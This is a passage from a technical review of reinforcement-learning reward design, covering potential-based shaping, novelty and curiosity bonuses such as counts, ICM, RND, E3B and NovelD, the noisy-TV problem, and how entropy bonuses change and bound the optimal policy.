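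They tested this in a two-by-two grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and advice that gave a reward of 1 for moving away from the goal. An agent using the original method never settled on the shortest route, even when they raised its initial rate of random actions from 0.1 to 0.5. An agent using the corrected rule did settle on it. The original experiments could not have revealed the problem because they used only good advice, which sped up learning.

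However, the correction removed the benefit. In the same small grid, the corrected agent with good advice learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues attribute this to the timing of the updates. Positive advice makes the potential increasingly negative, so the value the agent adds back is lower than the one that shaped its earlier rewards, and this counts against the actions the advice recommends. They concluded that advice should influence the choice of actions rather than the reward, and that this influence should fade to zero.

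### Why training curves can mislead

Training software usually plots the plain sum of rewards in each episode, without discounting. For the shaping term, that sum does not telescope. Each intermediate state contributes $\gamma\Phi$ on arrival and $-\Phi$ on departure, which leaves $-(1-\gamma)\Phi$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Phi(s_t)$$

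The last sum depends on which states the agent passes through. In the corridor, walking from square 2 through square 3 to the goal gives a plotted shaping total of −2.3, while stepping back once on the way gives −2.8. The discounted total is −2 in both cases.

The gap can be large in long episodes. With γ = 0.99, an agent that spends 1,000 steps in states with an average potential of 50 loses about 500 points on the plot. At an average potential of 10, it would lose only about 100, so the curve falls as the agent reaches better states. When the potential is minus the distance to the goal, the agent gains points instead. Wandering for 1,000 steps at an average distance of 50 adds about 500 points, and this gain disappears once the agent learns to reach the goal quickly. In both cases, the curve can fall while the agent improves and the best policy stays the same.

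The remedy is to record the task reward separately and judge the agent by that.

### Why a safe potential can still slow learning

Policy invariance does not by itself imply faster learning, because the theorem holds for −Φ as well as for Φ. If shaping with one of these potentials leads an agent towards the goal, shaping with the other leads it away, yet both leave the optimal policy unchanged.

Even a constant shift of the potential can decide whether an agent learns in the time available. To add $b$ to the reward for every ordinary move, Müller and Kudenko shift the non-terminal potentials by $b/(\gamma-1)$, and they recommend

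$$b = (1-\gamma)\,Q_{\text{init}} - r_{\text{step}}$$

where $Q_{\text{init}}$ is the agent's starting value and $r_{\text{step}}$ is the usual task reward for a move.

One experiment used a square grid with γ = 0.95, a reward only at the goal, and starting values of −1, 0 and 1. For these values, the formula gives shifts of −0.05, 0 and 0.05 per move. For each starting value, only the matching shift produced the optimal policy within 250,000 steps, even though the potential measured the distance to the goal perfectly in every case.

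They also tested the idea with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. In Cart Pole, the agent gets a reward of 1 for every step that it keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart, and the potential was higher the more upright the pole was. With $b$ at or below zero, agents reliably learned faster than without shaping. With $b$ above zero, they consistently scored close to zero. A likely reason is that shaping then rewards the agent for ending the episode. At γ = 0.99, setting $b$ to 1 lowers the potentials by 100, so the agent gets a reward of roughly 100 for dropping the pole. Balancing it for long enough is still worth more, but an agent whose estimates start between about −1 and 1 first discovers the reward for dropping it.

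In Mountain Car, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley and earns −1 per step. Müller and Kudenko used the car's speed as the potential. Only shifts of 0 and 1 produced agents that reliably solved the task, and a shift of 1, which cancels the −1 per step, gave the best policies.

Adding a constant to a continuous potential cannot correct the sign of the shaping reward for every small change. Where the potential is positive, an improvement must exceed $(1-\gamma)\Phi(s)/\gamma$ to earn a positive shaping reward. Suppose a robot's potential rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 500 steps, by 0.002 per step, with γ = 0.99. Once the potential passes about 0.2, each further step earns a negative shaping reward. Agents that act many times per second are especially prone to this problem because each action makes so little progress.

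Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem by making the potential grow exponentially. The smallest improvement that earns a positive reward is then the same everywhere, if the shift matches the starting values. With their base of 32 and γ = 0.99, this minimum is about 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. A robot that needs 300 steps to reach its goal would exceed it on an average step, but one that needs 500 would not.

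### Evidence that shaping speeds up learning

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues proved in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (2022) that a good guess at the value function can reduce how much an agent needs to explore. They modified UCBVI, an algorithm for tasks with a finite number of states, which builds a model of the environment and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. Their version takes a guess $\tilde V(s)$ at each state's value and assumes that the optimal value is at most β times the guess. It makes the bonus smaller in states where the guess is low, and it caps each state's estimated value at $\beta\tilde V(s)$. If the cap on a region is below what the agent can already earn elsewhere, the agent has no reason to explore that region.

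Their result concerns regret, the total return that the agent loses during learning compared with an optimal policy. Up to constants, the regret after $T$ episodes is at most

$$B\,\log(T/\delta) + \text{UCBVI's regret on the remaining states}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. The remaining states are those that the guess could not rule out, and $B$ depends on the task and the quality of the guess but not on $T$. UCBVI's regret grows with the square root of $T$, much faster than the logarithm, so in the long run only the remaining states matter much. In their example, an agent starts in the middle of a maze and a good guess removes half of it from the search.

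This analysis shows rigorously how prior knowledge can save time, but the algorithm never adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward. It also assumes that the agent knows the reward function and can count its visits to each state, so the proof does not apply to a deep agent trained with a potential.

Experiments with deep agents have had mixed results. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid to run with PPO. They rewarded it for keeping its body upright, holding its hips and legs in a regular position and staying near a height of 0.6 metres, either by adding these terms directly to the reward or by using them as potentials. Over ten runs with each method, the humanoid learned only marginally faster with potential-based shaping than with direct shaping or no shaping. Results varied less between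 runs with potential-based shaping, with a variance of 0.95 compared with 1.9 for direct shaping and 2.0 for no shaping.

The two methods differed more clearly in how sensitive they were to tuning. When Jeon and colleagues varied the shaping weights from a tenth to ten times their usual values, performance on the main rewards changed far less with potential-based shaping than with direct shaping. At high weights, direct shaping made the robot run worse in order to keep its posture.

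However, the experiment used a γ of 1 in the shaping term, because training was unstable otherwise, and a discount factor of 0.99 for the return, so strict invariance no longer held. The robot gained Φ on entering a state and lost only 0.99Φ, after discounting, on leaving it, so it kept 1 per cent of the potential of every state it passed through. Apart from effects at the end of an episode, this is equivalent to rewarding the same qualities directly at about a hundredth of the weight. Even at ten times its usual weight, this version distorted the objective no more than direct shaping at about a tenth of its usual weight. The experiment is therefore good evidence that potentials are easier to tune, but it did not test the exact form that the theorem covers.

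Since a good potential resembles the optimal value function, an agent could use its own value estimates as the potential. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) set the potential to η times the agent's current estimate of the best action value in each state. They proved that the method converges for tabular agents if η is between −1 and $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$, an upper limit of only about 0.005 at γ = 0.99. The shaped values then differ from the original ones by the same amount for every action in a state, so the best policy stays the same.

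In practice, much larger values worked better. Adamczyk and colleagues trained DQN on 40 Atari games for 10 million steps each. An η of about 2, some 400 times the proven limit, did best overall. The median score rose from 45 to 60 per cent of human level. With the best η for each game, scores improved by more than 10 per cent in 21 games and fell in 6. These counts probably overstate the benefit, because the best of six settings, each averaged over five runs, will often beat a single baseline by luck.

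The source of the gain is also unclear, because some of it may have come from faster updates rather than better guidance. Adamczyk and colleagues proved that, for a simple agent that learns state values, their shaping is equivalent to dividing the rewards by 1 + η and multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η. At η = 2, that would triple the learning rate. For agents that learn action values, the shaping also penalises large differences between actions. Adamczyk and colleagues did not test DQN with a higher learning rate and no shaping.

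In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) trained a network to output a potential, using the judgments of a small vision-language model. They showed the vision-language model pairs of images from simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a window or a microwave, and asked which image was closer to the goal. They kept the potential between 0 and 0.9, below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and set it to zero in terminal states.

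The answers were right 48 to 75 per cent of the time across seven tasks, where always choosing the same image would have scored 49.5 per cent. Even so, the shaped agents learned faster in all seven tasks than agents with only the task reward, though only slightly faster in the two where the answers were no better than chance. When Müller and Kudenko instead added the second network's output directly to the reward, it interfered with learning in three of the five tasks in their main comparison. This supports using potentials when the source of guidance is unreliable.

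To measure how much the accuracy of the model's answers mattered, Müller and Kudenko replaced them with artificial answers of known accuracy in a door-opening task. Higher accuracy generally led to faster learning. Agents given mostly wrong answers tended to start more slowly than unshaped agents but eventually overtook them, even when every answer was wrong. Müller and Kudenko suggest that misleading potentials may still encourage useful exploration. But the unshaped agents also had a replay buffer five times as large, so shaping was not the only difference between the groups.

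Their potential changed throughout training, and they recomputed the shaping rewards in the buffer after each update. Bahrpeyma could not tell from their description whether they recomputed both potentials for each transition or only the next state's, and so did not confirm their claim of policy invariance. If they recomputed both, as seems likely, the agent had a valid shaped task after each update, but these tasks did not form the single changing process that Devlin and Kudenko's theorem covers.

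## How novelty bonuses change what an agent does

To write a useful potential, a designer has to know roughly where the goal is. A novelty bonus doesn't require this, but novelty is hard to quantify, and each of the usual formulas rewards something slightly different.

### Counts and pseudo-counts

The classic bonus for reaching a state $s$ is $\beta/\sqrt{N(s)}$, where $N(s)$ is the number of visits so far. The uncertainty in an average of $N$ observations shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the bonus tracks how wrong the agent's estimates for that state might still be. A bonus of $\beta/N(s)$ shrinks too fast to guarantee near-optimal behaviour.

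Since images rarely repeat exactly, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate from a density model, which assigns a probability to every possible image and learns from each one it receives. Let $\rho$ be the probability of an image before the model trains on it and $\rho'$ the probability just afterwards. If these were ordinary frequencies, $\rho$ would be $\hat N/\hat n$ and $\rho'$ would be $(\hat N+1)/(\hat n+1)$. Solving the two equations gives the pseudo-count:

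$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If one more sighting of an image raises its probability from 0.02 to 0.03, its pseudo-count is 1.94. If one more sighting of a second image raises its probability from 0.02 to only 0.0201, its pseudo-count is about 196. The bonus was $0.05/\sqrt{\hat N + 0.01}$, so the first image would earn about 0.036 and the second about 0.0036.

The best-known test of novelty bonuses was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with rare rewards and rooms full of traps. Most earlier agents had scored close to zero on it. Within 50 million frames, an agent with a novelty bonus learned to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

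The bonus depends on how much the density model changes when it is trained on an image, although the pseudo-count is meant to measure familiarity. The model therefore determines which images count as similar, whether or not their differences matter for the task.

### Prediction errors

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, rewarded an agent for failing to predict the consequences of its actions. They did not want it to predict raw images, because an agent watching leaves in a breeze could never predict every pixel and would stay curious about the leaves for ever. Their intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) predicts a compressed description of each image instead:

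1. An encoder turns two successive images into lists of numbers, $\phi(s_t)$ and $\phi(s_{t+1})$. An inverse model guesses from these which action the agent took. Training the two together gives the encoder no reason to describe anything that the agent's actions don't affect, such as leaves.
2. A forward model predicts $\phi(s_{t+1})$ from $\phi(s_t)$ and the action. Its prediction is $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$.
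3. The bonus is the size of the error, $\frac{\eta}{2}\lVert\hat\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_{t+1})\rVert^2$, where $\eta$ sets the scale.

ICM is meant to measure what the agent has yet to learn about how its actions affect the world. But it also rewards prediction errors that learning cannot remove, if those errors appear in the encoder's features.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on prediction error alone, with no task reward, in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. With ICM's encoder, the agents outscored a random player in 75 per cent of the Atari games. In Breakout, they kept the ball in play because losing the last life brought back a wall of bricks they had already seen many times. In some games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, they could do worse than random play. Burda and colleagues suggest that the agents scored well where they did because game designers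 lead players through a game so that new sights and points tend to come together.

Random network distillation (RND), which Burda, Edwards and colleagues introduced in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), predicts nothing about the future. One network, $f$, has random weights that never change. A second network, $\hat f$, trains on the states the agent visits to copy the first one's output. The bonus is the remaining difference:

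$$\lVert \hat f(s) - f(s)\rVert^2$$

Neural networks make smaller errors on inputs similar to their training data, so the bonus is large for unfamiliar images. A forward model can also make large errors because the next state is random or because the model lacks the information or capacity to predict it. RND avoids both problems, since its target network $f$ always gives the same output for the same image and its predictor $\hat f$ can be built to represent $f$. But $\hat f$ may still train poorly, and RND rewards any unfamiliar image, even if only random specks on the screen make it unfamiliar.

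### Bonuses that reset each episode

If every episode takes place in a newly generated maze, it makes sense to reward the agent for covering new ground within the episode. E3B, from Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, does this with ICM's kind of encoder. If $\phi_t$ is the encoder's description of the state at step $t$, the bonus at that step is

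$$\phi_t^{\top}\,C^{-1}\,\phi_t,\qquad\text{where}\quad C=\lambda I+\phi_1\phi_1^{\top}+\dots+\phi_{t-1}\phi_{t-1}^{\top}$$

The matrix $C$ summarises the descriptions of the states so far in the episode, and a small constant $\lambda$ ensures that it has an inverse. The bonus is high when the new description points in a direction that was rare among earlier ones. If each state had its own entry in $\phi$, the bonus would be $1/(n+\lambda)$, where $n$ is the number of earlier visits to that state in the episode.

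NovelD combines a lifelong measure of novelty with an episodic one. If $w(s)$ is the RND error, the bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$\max\big(w(s')-\alpha\,w(s),\,0\big)\times\mathbb{1}[\text{first visit to } s' \text{ this episode}]$$

The bonus rewards the agent for moving from familiar into less familiar territory. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (2022) explains that the agent loses nothing by going back, because the bonus is cut off at zero. According to the survey *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), limiting the bonus to first visits stops the agent from stepping back and forth across the border to collect it repeatedly.

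When Henaff and colleagues removed the episodic count from NovelD and two similar methods, all three failed to learn in a simple grid world. NovelD also failed in dungeon tasks where a clock on the screen made every observation unique, so every step counted as a first visit. Counting only the agent's position solved one of these tasks and counting only the on-screen messages solved another, but neither count solved both.

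### Why none of them is potential-based

A potential-based term adds the same discounted total, the negative of the starting state's potential, to every policy's return. A novelty bonus is useful because it gives more reward to a policy that visits new places than to one that stays put, so it cannot be potential-based.

NovelD's bonus comes closest to potential-based shaping. With $\alpha = 1/\gamma$, a fixed novelty measure $w$ and no cut-off or first-visit condition, it would be exactly the shaping term for the potential $w/\gamma$. But the cut-off keeps gains in novelty and discards losses, the same mistake Randløv and Alstrøm made when they rewarded their bicycle agent for progress. The first-visit condition limits how often the agent can collect a gain, but the total bonus still depends on the agent's route.

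Suppose an agent in the five-cell maze, with γ = 0.9 and a count bonus of weight 1, has visited B, C and D 99 times each but has never entered the dead end X. Its next arrival in X earns a bonus of 1, while its next arrival in B, C or D earns 0.1. The exit carries no bonus. From B, going straight out earns a total of 1.00, while the detour through X earns 1.90. If the other bonuses stayed at 0.1, the detour would remain attractive until the agent had visited X about 100 times.

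This distortion fades, but E3B's bonus starts again in every episode. If a first visit earns 1 and a second earns 1/2, a weight above about 0.14 always makes the detour better than going straight out, however many times the agent has seen X. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) proved in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that bonuses for information gain, the reduction in the agent's uncertainty about how the environment works, shrink to zero as the agent becomes certain. Prediction-error bonuses lack this guarantee where outcomes are random, and Caron and colleagues warn that a persistent bonus may pull the final policy away from the best one.

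### The noisy television

Pathak and colleagues credit Jürgen Schmidhuber with the standard example of a bonus that never fades, a television showing white noise. The next picture is always unpredictable, so an agent rewarded for prediction errors can watch forever without learning anything.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* distinguishes a television that is already on from one that the agent switches on itself. ICM's encoder is designed to ignore the first, because the agent's actions don't affect the picture. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that ICM remains vulnerable if the agent can control the television. When Burda and colleagues put a television in a 3D maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel, learning slowed drastically.

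Burda and colleagues also encountered the problem without adding a television to the environment. They compared RND with a forward-model bonus in a version of Montezuma's Revenge that sometimes repeats the player's previous action at random, so an agent near a doorway couldn't predict whether its next step would take it through. The forward-model agent ended up going back and forth between two rooms. Its mean score was 400, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no bonus and 8,152 for RND.

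Noise in the image itself can still distract RND. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) placed a noisy television in a maze and found that RND agents kept earning reward for watching it. Of the methods tested, only RND with an added memory for familiar kinds of surprise did better than no bonus, scoring 0.9 against 0.85. The bonus therefore depends on which input RND receives. In a grid world where half the cells show random pictures, *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests RND both on the agent's position and on the picture, to separate the novelty of a place from the novelty of what appears there.

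Count-based bonuses have a mixed record too. Agents with these bonuses reliably avoided noisy televisions in small grid worlds, according to *How to Stay Curious*, but Pathak and colleagues argue that such agents get stuck watching them. The outcome probably depends on whether the pictures repeat, because an agent soon becomes familiar with ten pictures, while white noise keeps producing new ones.

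Agents can be distracted by more than noise. Chen (2021) found in *Understanding Bonus-Based Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that irrelevant features such as colour could bias exploration, and that agents that saw only part of their surroundings could be distracted in similar ways.

An old proposal is to reward an agent for improving its predictions instead of for prediction error. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* does this with a second network that estimates how large the forward model's error was before its latest update. The bonus is that estimate minus the current error. On pure noise the model doesn't improve, so the bonus should be close to zero. In noisy mazes and Atari games, agents using this method explored more and scored higher than those using several alternatives.

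### Agents that stay near danger

RND agents also developed a habit that Burda and colleagues call "dancing with skulls". Once an agent in Montezuma's Revenge had collected all the task rewards it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges.

Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations are hard to reach and so stay rare in the agent's experience, which keeps the bonus for reaching them high. The way they calculated returns may also have encouraged the agent to take risks. Dying ended future task rewards but not future bonuses, so an agent with no more task rewards in reach had little reason to avoid dying.

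The bonus was also too weak to support some long plans. To finish the first level, the agent has to save two keys for the final doors and give up the immediate rewards for using them earlier, which RND agents rarely did.

### The 2019 Atari comparison

The success in Montezuma's Revenge did not carry over to Atari games in general. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues added pseudo-counts, ICM and RND to the same agent, an improved version of DQN called Rainbow. They tuned each method on Montezuma's Revenge and trained the agent with each one for 200 million frames per game.

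In Montezuma's Revenge, all the bonuses clearly beat ε-greedy exploration, and the original pseudo-count method matched the newer ones at about 5,000 points. But in five of the six other hard exploration games, the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy, and in Gravitar they did clearly worse. In easier games, pseudo-counts usually lowered the score, while RND and ICM matched ε-greedy.

Ali Taïga and colleagues tested the bonus formula from random network distillation (RND) without the original work's other techniques. The original agents had also trained on nearly 2 billion frames, so the comparison was not a full test of RND. But the researchers did show that much of the apparent progress in exploration had come from better underlying agents and longer training.

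### What changed in five small mazes

Scores alone don't show how a bonus alters behaviour. Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, compared where agents actually went, using maps that an agent can mostly learn without a bonus. They chose five maps from MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds:

- In DoorKey-8x8, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. DoorKey-16x16 is a larger version.
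- Empty-16x16 has a goal in the far corner and no obstacles.
- FourRooms puts the agent and the goal in random places in four connected rooms.
- RedBlueDoors-8x8 requires the agent to open a red door and then a blue one.

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues trained seven PPO agents, each of which saw a 7-by-7 patch of the grid. The only task reward came at the end of a successful episode and was larger for faster solutions. One agent had no bonus. Three others each had one bonus, based on visit counts ($1/\sqrt{N}$), policy entropy or ICM prediction error. The remaining three had the same bonuses corrected by generalized reward matching (GRM), which rewrites a bonus so that it cannot change the best policy. The researchers tuned the bonus weight separately for each method and map, and trained each agent ten times on each map. Each run lasted 1,000 rounds of 128 steps in 16 parallel copies of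 the environment, or about 2 million steps.

On DoorKey-8x8, bonuses helped. The agent without a bonus failed in two of ten runs and averaged about 0.78, against a maximum of around 0.95. The count agent learned fastest, followed by the ICM agent. The entropy agent did not do much better than the agent without a bonus and also failed in two runs. On the larger DoorKey map, only the count agents learned the task, in four of ten runs without the correction and six with it.

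On FourRooms, every bonus except corrected entropy lowered the average return, though the count bonus and corrected ICM lowered it only slightly. The agents did not cover noticeably more of the map. Heatmaps showed that the entropy and ICM agents spent much of their time searching in and around the starting room.

Results on the other two maps were mixed. Most bonuses made learning slightly faster on Empty. On RedBlueDoors, the agent without a bonus again failed twice, while the count and ICM agents succeeded in all ten runs. The entropy agent settled on a poor policy of ignoring the blue door.

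Villalobos-Arias and colleagues measured policy divergence by running each trained agent for 5,000 steps on ten versions of a map and comparing the time it spent on each square with the time spent there by the agent without a bonus. A score of 0 means identical visiting patterns and 2 means no overlap. They left out the larger DoorKey map because most agents had not learned it.

| Agent | DoorKey-8x8 | Empty-16x16 | FourRooms | RedBlueDoors-8x8 |
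|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Count, corrected | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Entropy | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Entropy, corrected | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| ICM | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| ICM, corrected | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

A divergence of 0.8 means the two agents distributed 40 per cent of their time differently. A high divergence was not always bad. The entropy agent on Empty diverged by 0.77 because it had found an almost perfect route, while the agent without a bonus still took inefficient ones. The table doesn't show how much two agents without a bonus would differ after separate training runs, so some of the divergence may be due to chance.

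The correction reduced divergence in only five of the twelve comparisons. Its guarantee applies to the best policy, not to the policy an agent has reached after 2 million steps, so these results don't contradict it. In two of the comparisons, the corrected count agent also had a much smaller bonus weight than the uncorrected one, so the correction was not the only difference between them.

### When the highest bonus goes to the less informed agent

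Experiments like these can't easily show whether a bonus favoured the wrong behaviour or the agent hadn't finished learning. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, avoided this problem by working out mathematically which policies maximise each bonus. In their main example, which has no task reward, they check only whether the agent with the highest bonus is also the best informed.

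In the example, a machine has an alarm that may ring a single time, at a moment the agent can't know in advance, or may stay silent for ever. The agent's first action puts the machine permanently into one of two modes:

- Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes dark.
- Playing reveals nothing about the alarm but keeps the display on. From then on, the agent's buttons choose the digit on the display, and a coin flip chooses its colour.

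In both modes, the agent can detect the alarm if it rings. The agent starts with a correct model of how the display works, so it learns nothing from interacting with the display.

Viteri and colleagues consider one policy at least as informative as another if its record of actions and observations is enough to simulate the other's record as accurately as desired, whatever the truth about the alarm. An inspecting agent can simulate playing by flipping its own coins and copying the alarm signals it hears. A playing agent cannot simulate inspecting. However long it has waited, silence could mean that the alarm will never ring or that it will ring later, so in the worst case its answer is no better than a guess. Inspecting is therefore strictly more informative, but three common kinds of bonus favour playing:

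- **Counts.** The digits and colours make four possible observations. After inspecting, the agent sees almost nothing but the code for "dark display" or "no alarm", which are the same. Over $t$ steps, it collects a count bonus of about $2\sqrt t$. A playing agent that always presses the button for the higher digit spreads its observations over three codes and collects about $3.4\sqrt t$. For any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the bonus skips inspection.
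- **Surprise.** This bonus is larger for less probable observations. The two opening moves are equally surprising on average, but afterwards each coin flip on the display is worth one bit, for ever. Playing wins at every discount factor below 1.
- **Empowerment.** This bonus measures how much the agent's actions can influence what it observes. The buttons control the digit only while the display is on, so playing wins again.

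Bonuses for information gain do better because they depend on changes in the agent's beliefs. With any discount factor below 1, or over any finite number of steps, the information bonus rewards inspecting more than playing. So does the Brier bonus, which sums the squared changes in the probabilities the agent assigns to each possibility. Without discounting, however, inspecting and playing earn the same total bonus over an infinite future. A playing agent's average uncertainty also shrinks to zero as it listens, although no finite wait is guaranteed to settle the question.

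Viteri and colleagues proved that this tie cannot happen if there are finitely many possible worlds, actions and observations, and each world has a positive starting probability. A more informative policy then always earns a higher undiscounted total of information or Brier bonus. If any policies are at least as informative as every other policy, they are exactly the ones that maximise the bonus. With infinitely many worlds, the proof for the information bonus needs further conditions, including finite initial uncertainty.

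Information and Brier bonuses add up, in expectation, to the change in a single score of the agent's beliefs, so several small steps earn no more than one large step to the same beliefs. The proof resembles the one for potentials. Other measures of belief change lack this property. Suppose an agent can learn four coin flips at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. The information bonus is 4 bits for the first option and 3 bits for the second. A bonus equal to the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities for the 16 possible outcomes is 1.875 for the first option and 3 for the second, so the agent earns more by learning less.

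These results concern agents that maximise the bonus perfectly and have no other reward. An agent that also has a task reward might still inspect when the answer would help with the task, and an agent in training might never find the policy with the highest bonus.

### Why the task reward matters

Whether a bonus helps also depends on what the agent can already learn from the task reward. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, tested E3B and NovelD on agents with different kinds of memory. In one task, MysteryPath, the agent has to find an invisible path. A wrong step sends it back to the start, so it has to remember which steps were safe. They trained each agent ten times under four versions of the task reward. The table gives the success rates for RetNet, one type of memory network.

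| Task reward | No bonus | E3B | NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|
| For reaching the goal only | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Also for each step forward along the path | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Also, slightly, for returning to known squares | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| With a small penalty for each step off the path | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

E3B and NovelD both helped a lot when the only task reward was at the goal. When the task reward also marked progress along the path, E3B made four of the five agents with memory worse, while NovelD did much less harm. Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute this to E3B giving a bonus at every step, which interferes with an already informative task reward. But agents still needed a bonus when the extra rewards were for returning to known squares. They did badly without one and recovered with one.

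The penalty did not change the best policy, because an agent that knows the path never incurs it. But every agent without a bonus learned to stay on squares it knew to be safe and never reached the goal. Both bonuses got the agents with memory moving again. E3B's bonus was 2.6 times the size of the penalty and NovelD's was only 0.3 times, so a bonus did not have to be larger than the penalty to have this effect.

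The benefit also depended on whether the agent could use what it found. On MysteryPath with a reward only at the goal, E3B raised the success rate of a GRU, an older type of memory network, from 0.14 to just 0.18, while the success rate of an agent with no memory fell from 0.06 to zero. In a simpler task, where the agent had to look for an object and remember which one it was, E3B raised the GRU's score from chance level, 0.50, to 0.92. Neither bonus made a meaningful difference in a third task, where the agent had to repeat a sequence in reverse. Its actions didn't affect what it was shown, so it had nothing to explore.

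## How entropy bonuses change the best policy

Most novelty bonuses shrink as the agent becomes familiar with its environment, but an agent can keep collecting an entropy bonus after it has nothing left to discover. Unless the designer lowers the entropy weight to zero, the best policy for task reward plus entropy stays different from the best policy for the task alone.

### The maximum-entropy objective

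The entropy of a policy π in state $s$ is

$$H(\pi(\cdot\mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

For continuous actions, such as motor torques, entropy is an integral instead of a sum and can be negative. A uniform distribution from −1 to 1 has entropy log 2, about 0.69, while one from −0.1 to 0.1 has entropy log 0.2, about −1.61.

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it, adds this entropy to the reward at every step:

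$$J_\alpha(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(r_t + \alpha\,H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big]$$

To find the best policy, suppose the agent knows the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action in state $s$, counting all later rewards and all later entropy. It then has to choose probabilities that maximise the average of $Q$ plus α times the entropy. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, solve this by comparing every candidate with the Boltzmann policy:

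$$\pi_B(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)}{Z(s)}, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_a \exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$$

Taking logarithms gives $Q(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi_B(a\mid s) + \alpha\log Z(s)$. Putting this into the quantity to be maximised gives, for any policy π,

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot\mid s)) = \alpha\log Z(s) - \alpha\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_B(a\mid s)}$$

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and the Boltzmann policy. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same. The Boltzmann policy is therefore the best choice, and it earns the soft value

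$$V(s) = \alpha\log\sum_a \exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$$

The soft value lies between the value of the best action and that value plus α log|A|, where α is the temperature and |A| is the number of actions. It approaches the ordinary maximum as the temperature falls. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) points out that the same happens as the rewards grow. At any positive temperature, having several good actions raises a state's soft value. For example, a state with two actions worth 1 each has a soft value of 1 + α log 2.

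Adding potential-based shaping to this objective still doesn't change the best policy. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that a penalty on the policy works like a change to the reward that depends on the policy. For any one policy, the entropy bonus is therefore extra reward, and the shaping terms still add up to −Φ(s₀). In the Boltzmann formula, the potential lowers every action value in a state by Φ(s), which multiplies the numerator and $Z(s)$ by the same factor and so doesn't change the probabilities. For the same reason, no fixed potential can undo an entropy bonus's effect on the best policy.

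### How much true return the bonus can cost

When the number of actions is finite, the loss has a simple limit. The policy that maximises $J_\alpha$ scores at least as well on that objective as the task's best policy does, so it must make up in entropy whatever it gives up in task reward. Entropy is at most log|A| per step, which gives

$$\text{lost true return} \le \frac{\alpha\log|A|}{1-\gamma}$$

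This is a special case of a bound that *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves for any reference policy. In the five-cell maze, with four actions and γ = 0.9, the limit is about 0.14 at a temperature of 0.01. At a temperature of 0.1 it is 1.39, which is uninformative because the agent can never earn more than 1.

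The actual loss at the lower temperature is less than 0.001. Müller and Cayci explain why the simple bound is so loose by proving that in finite problems the loss eventually shrinks exponentially as the temperature falls, roughly as $e^{-\Delta/\alpha}$, where Δ is the smallest gap in any state between the values of the best and next-best actions. (The full result has a further factor that grows more slowly but can be large.) In the maze, Δ is about 0.07, the value lost by wasting one move in cell A. A temperature of 0.01 is well below this gap and a temperature of 0.1 is above it. The gaps may be much smaller for robots that choose actions many times per second, because one poor action hardly matters. A temperature that looks low can therefore still change their behaviour a good deal.

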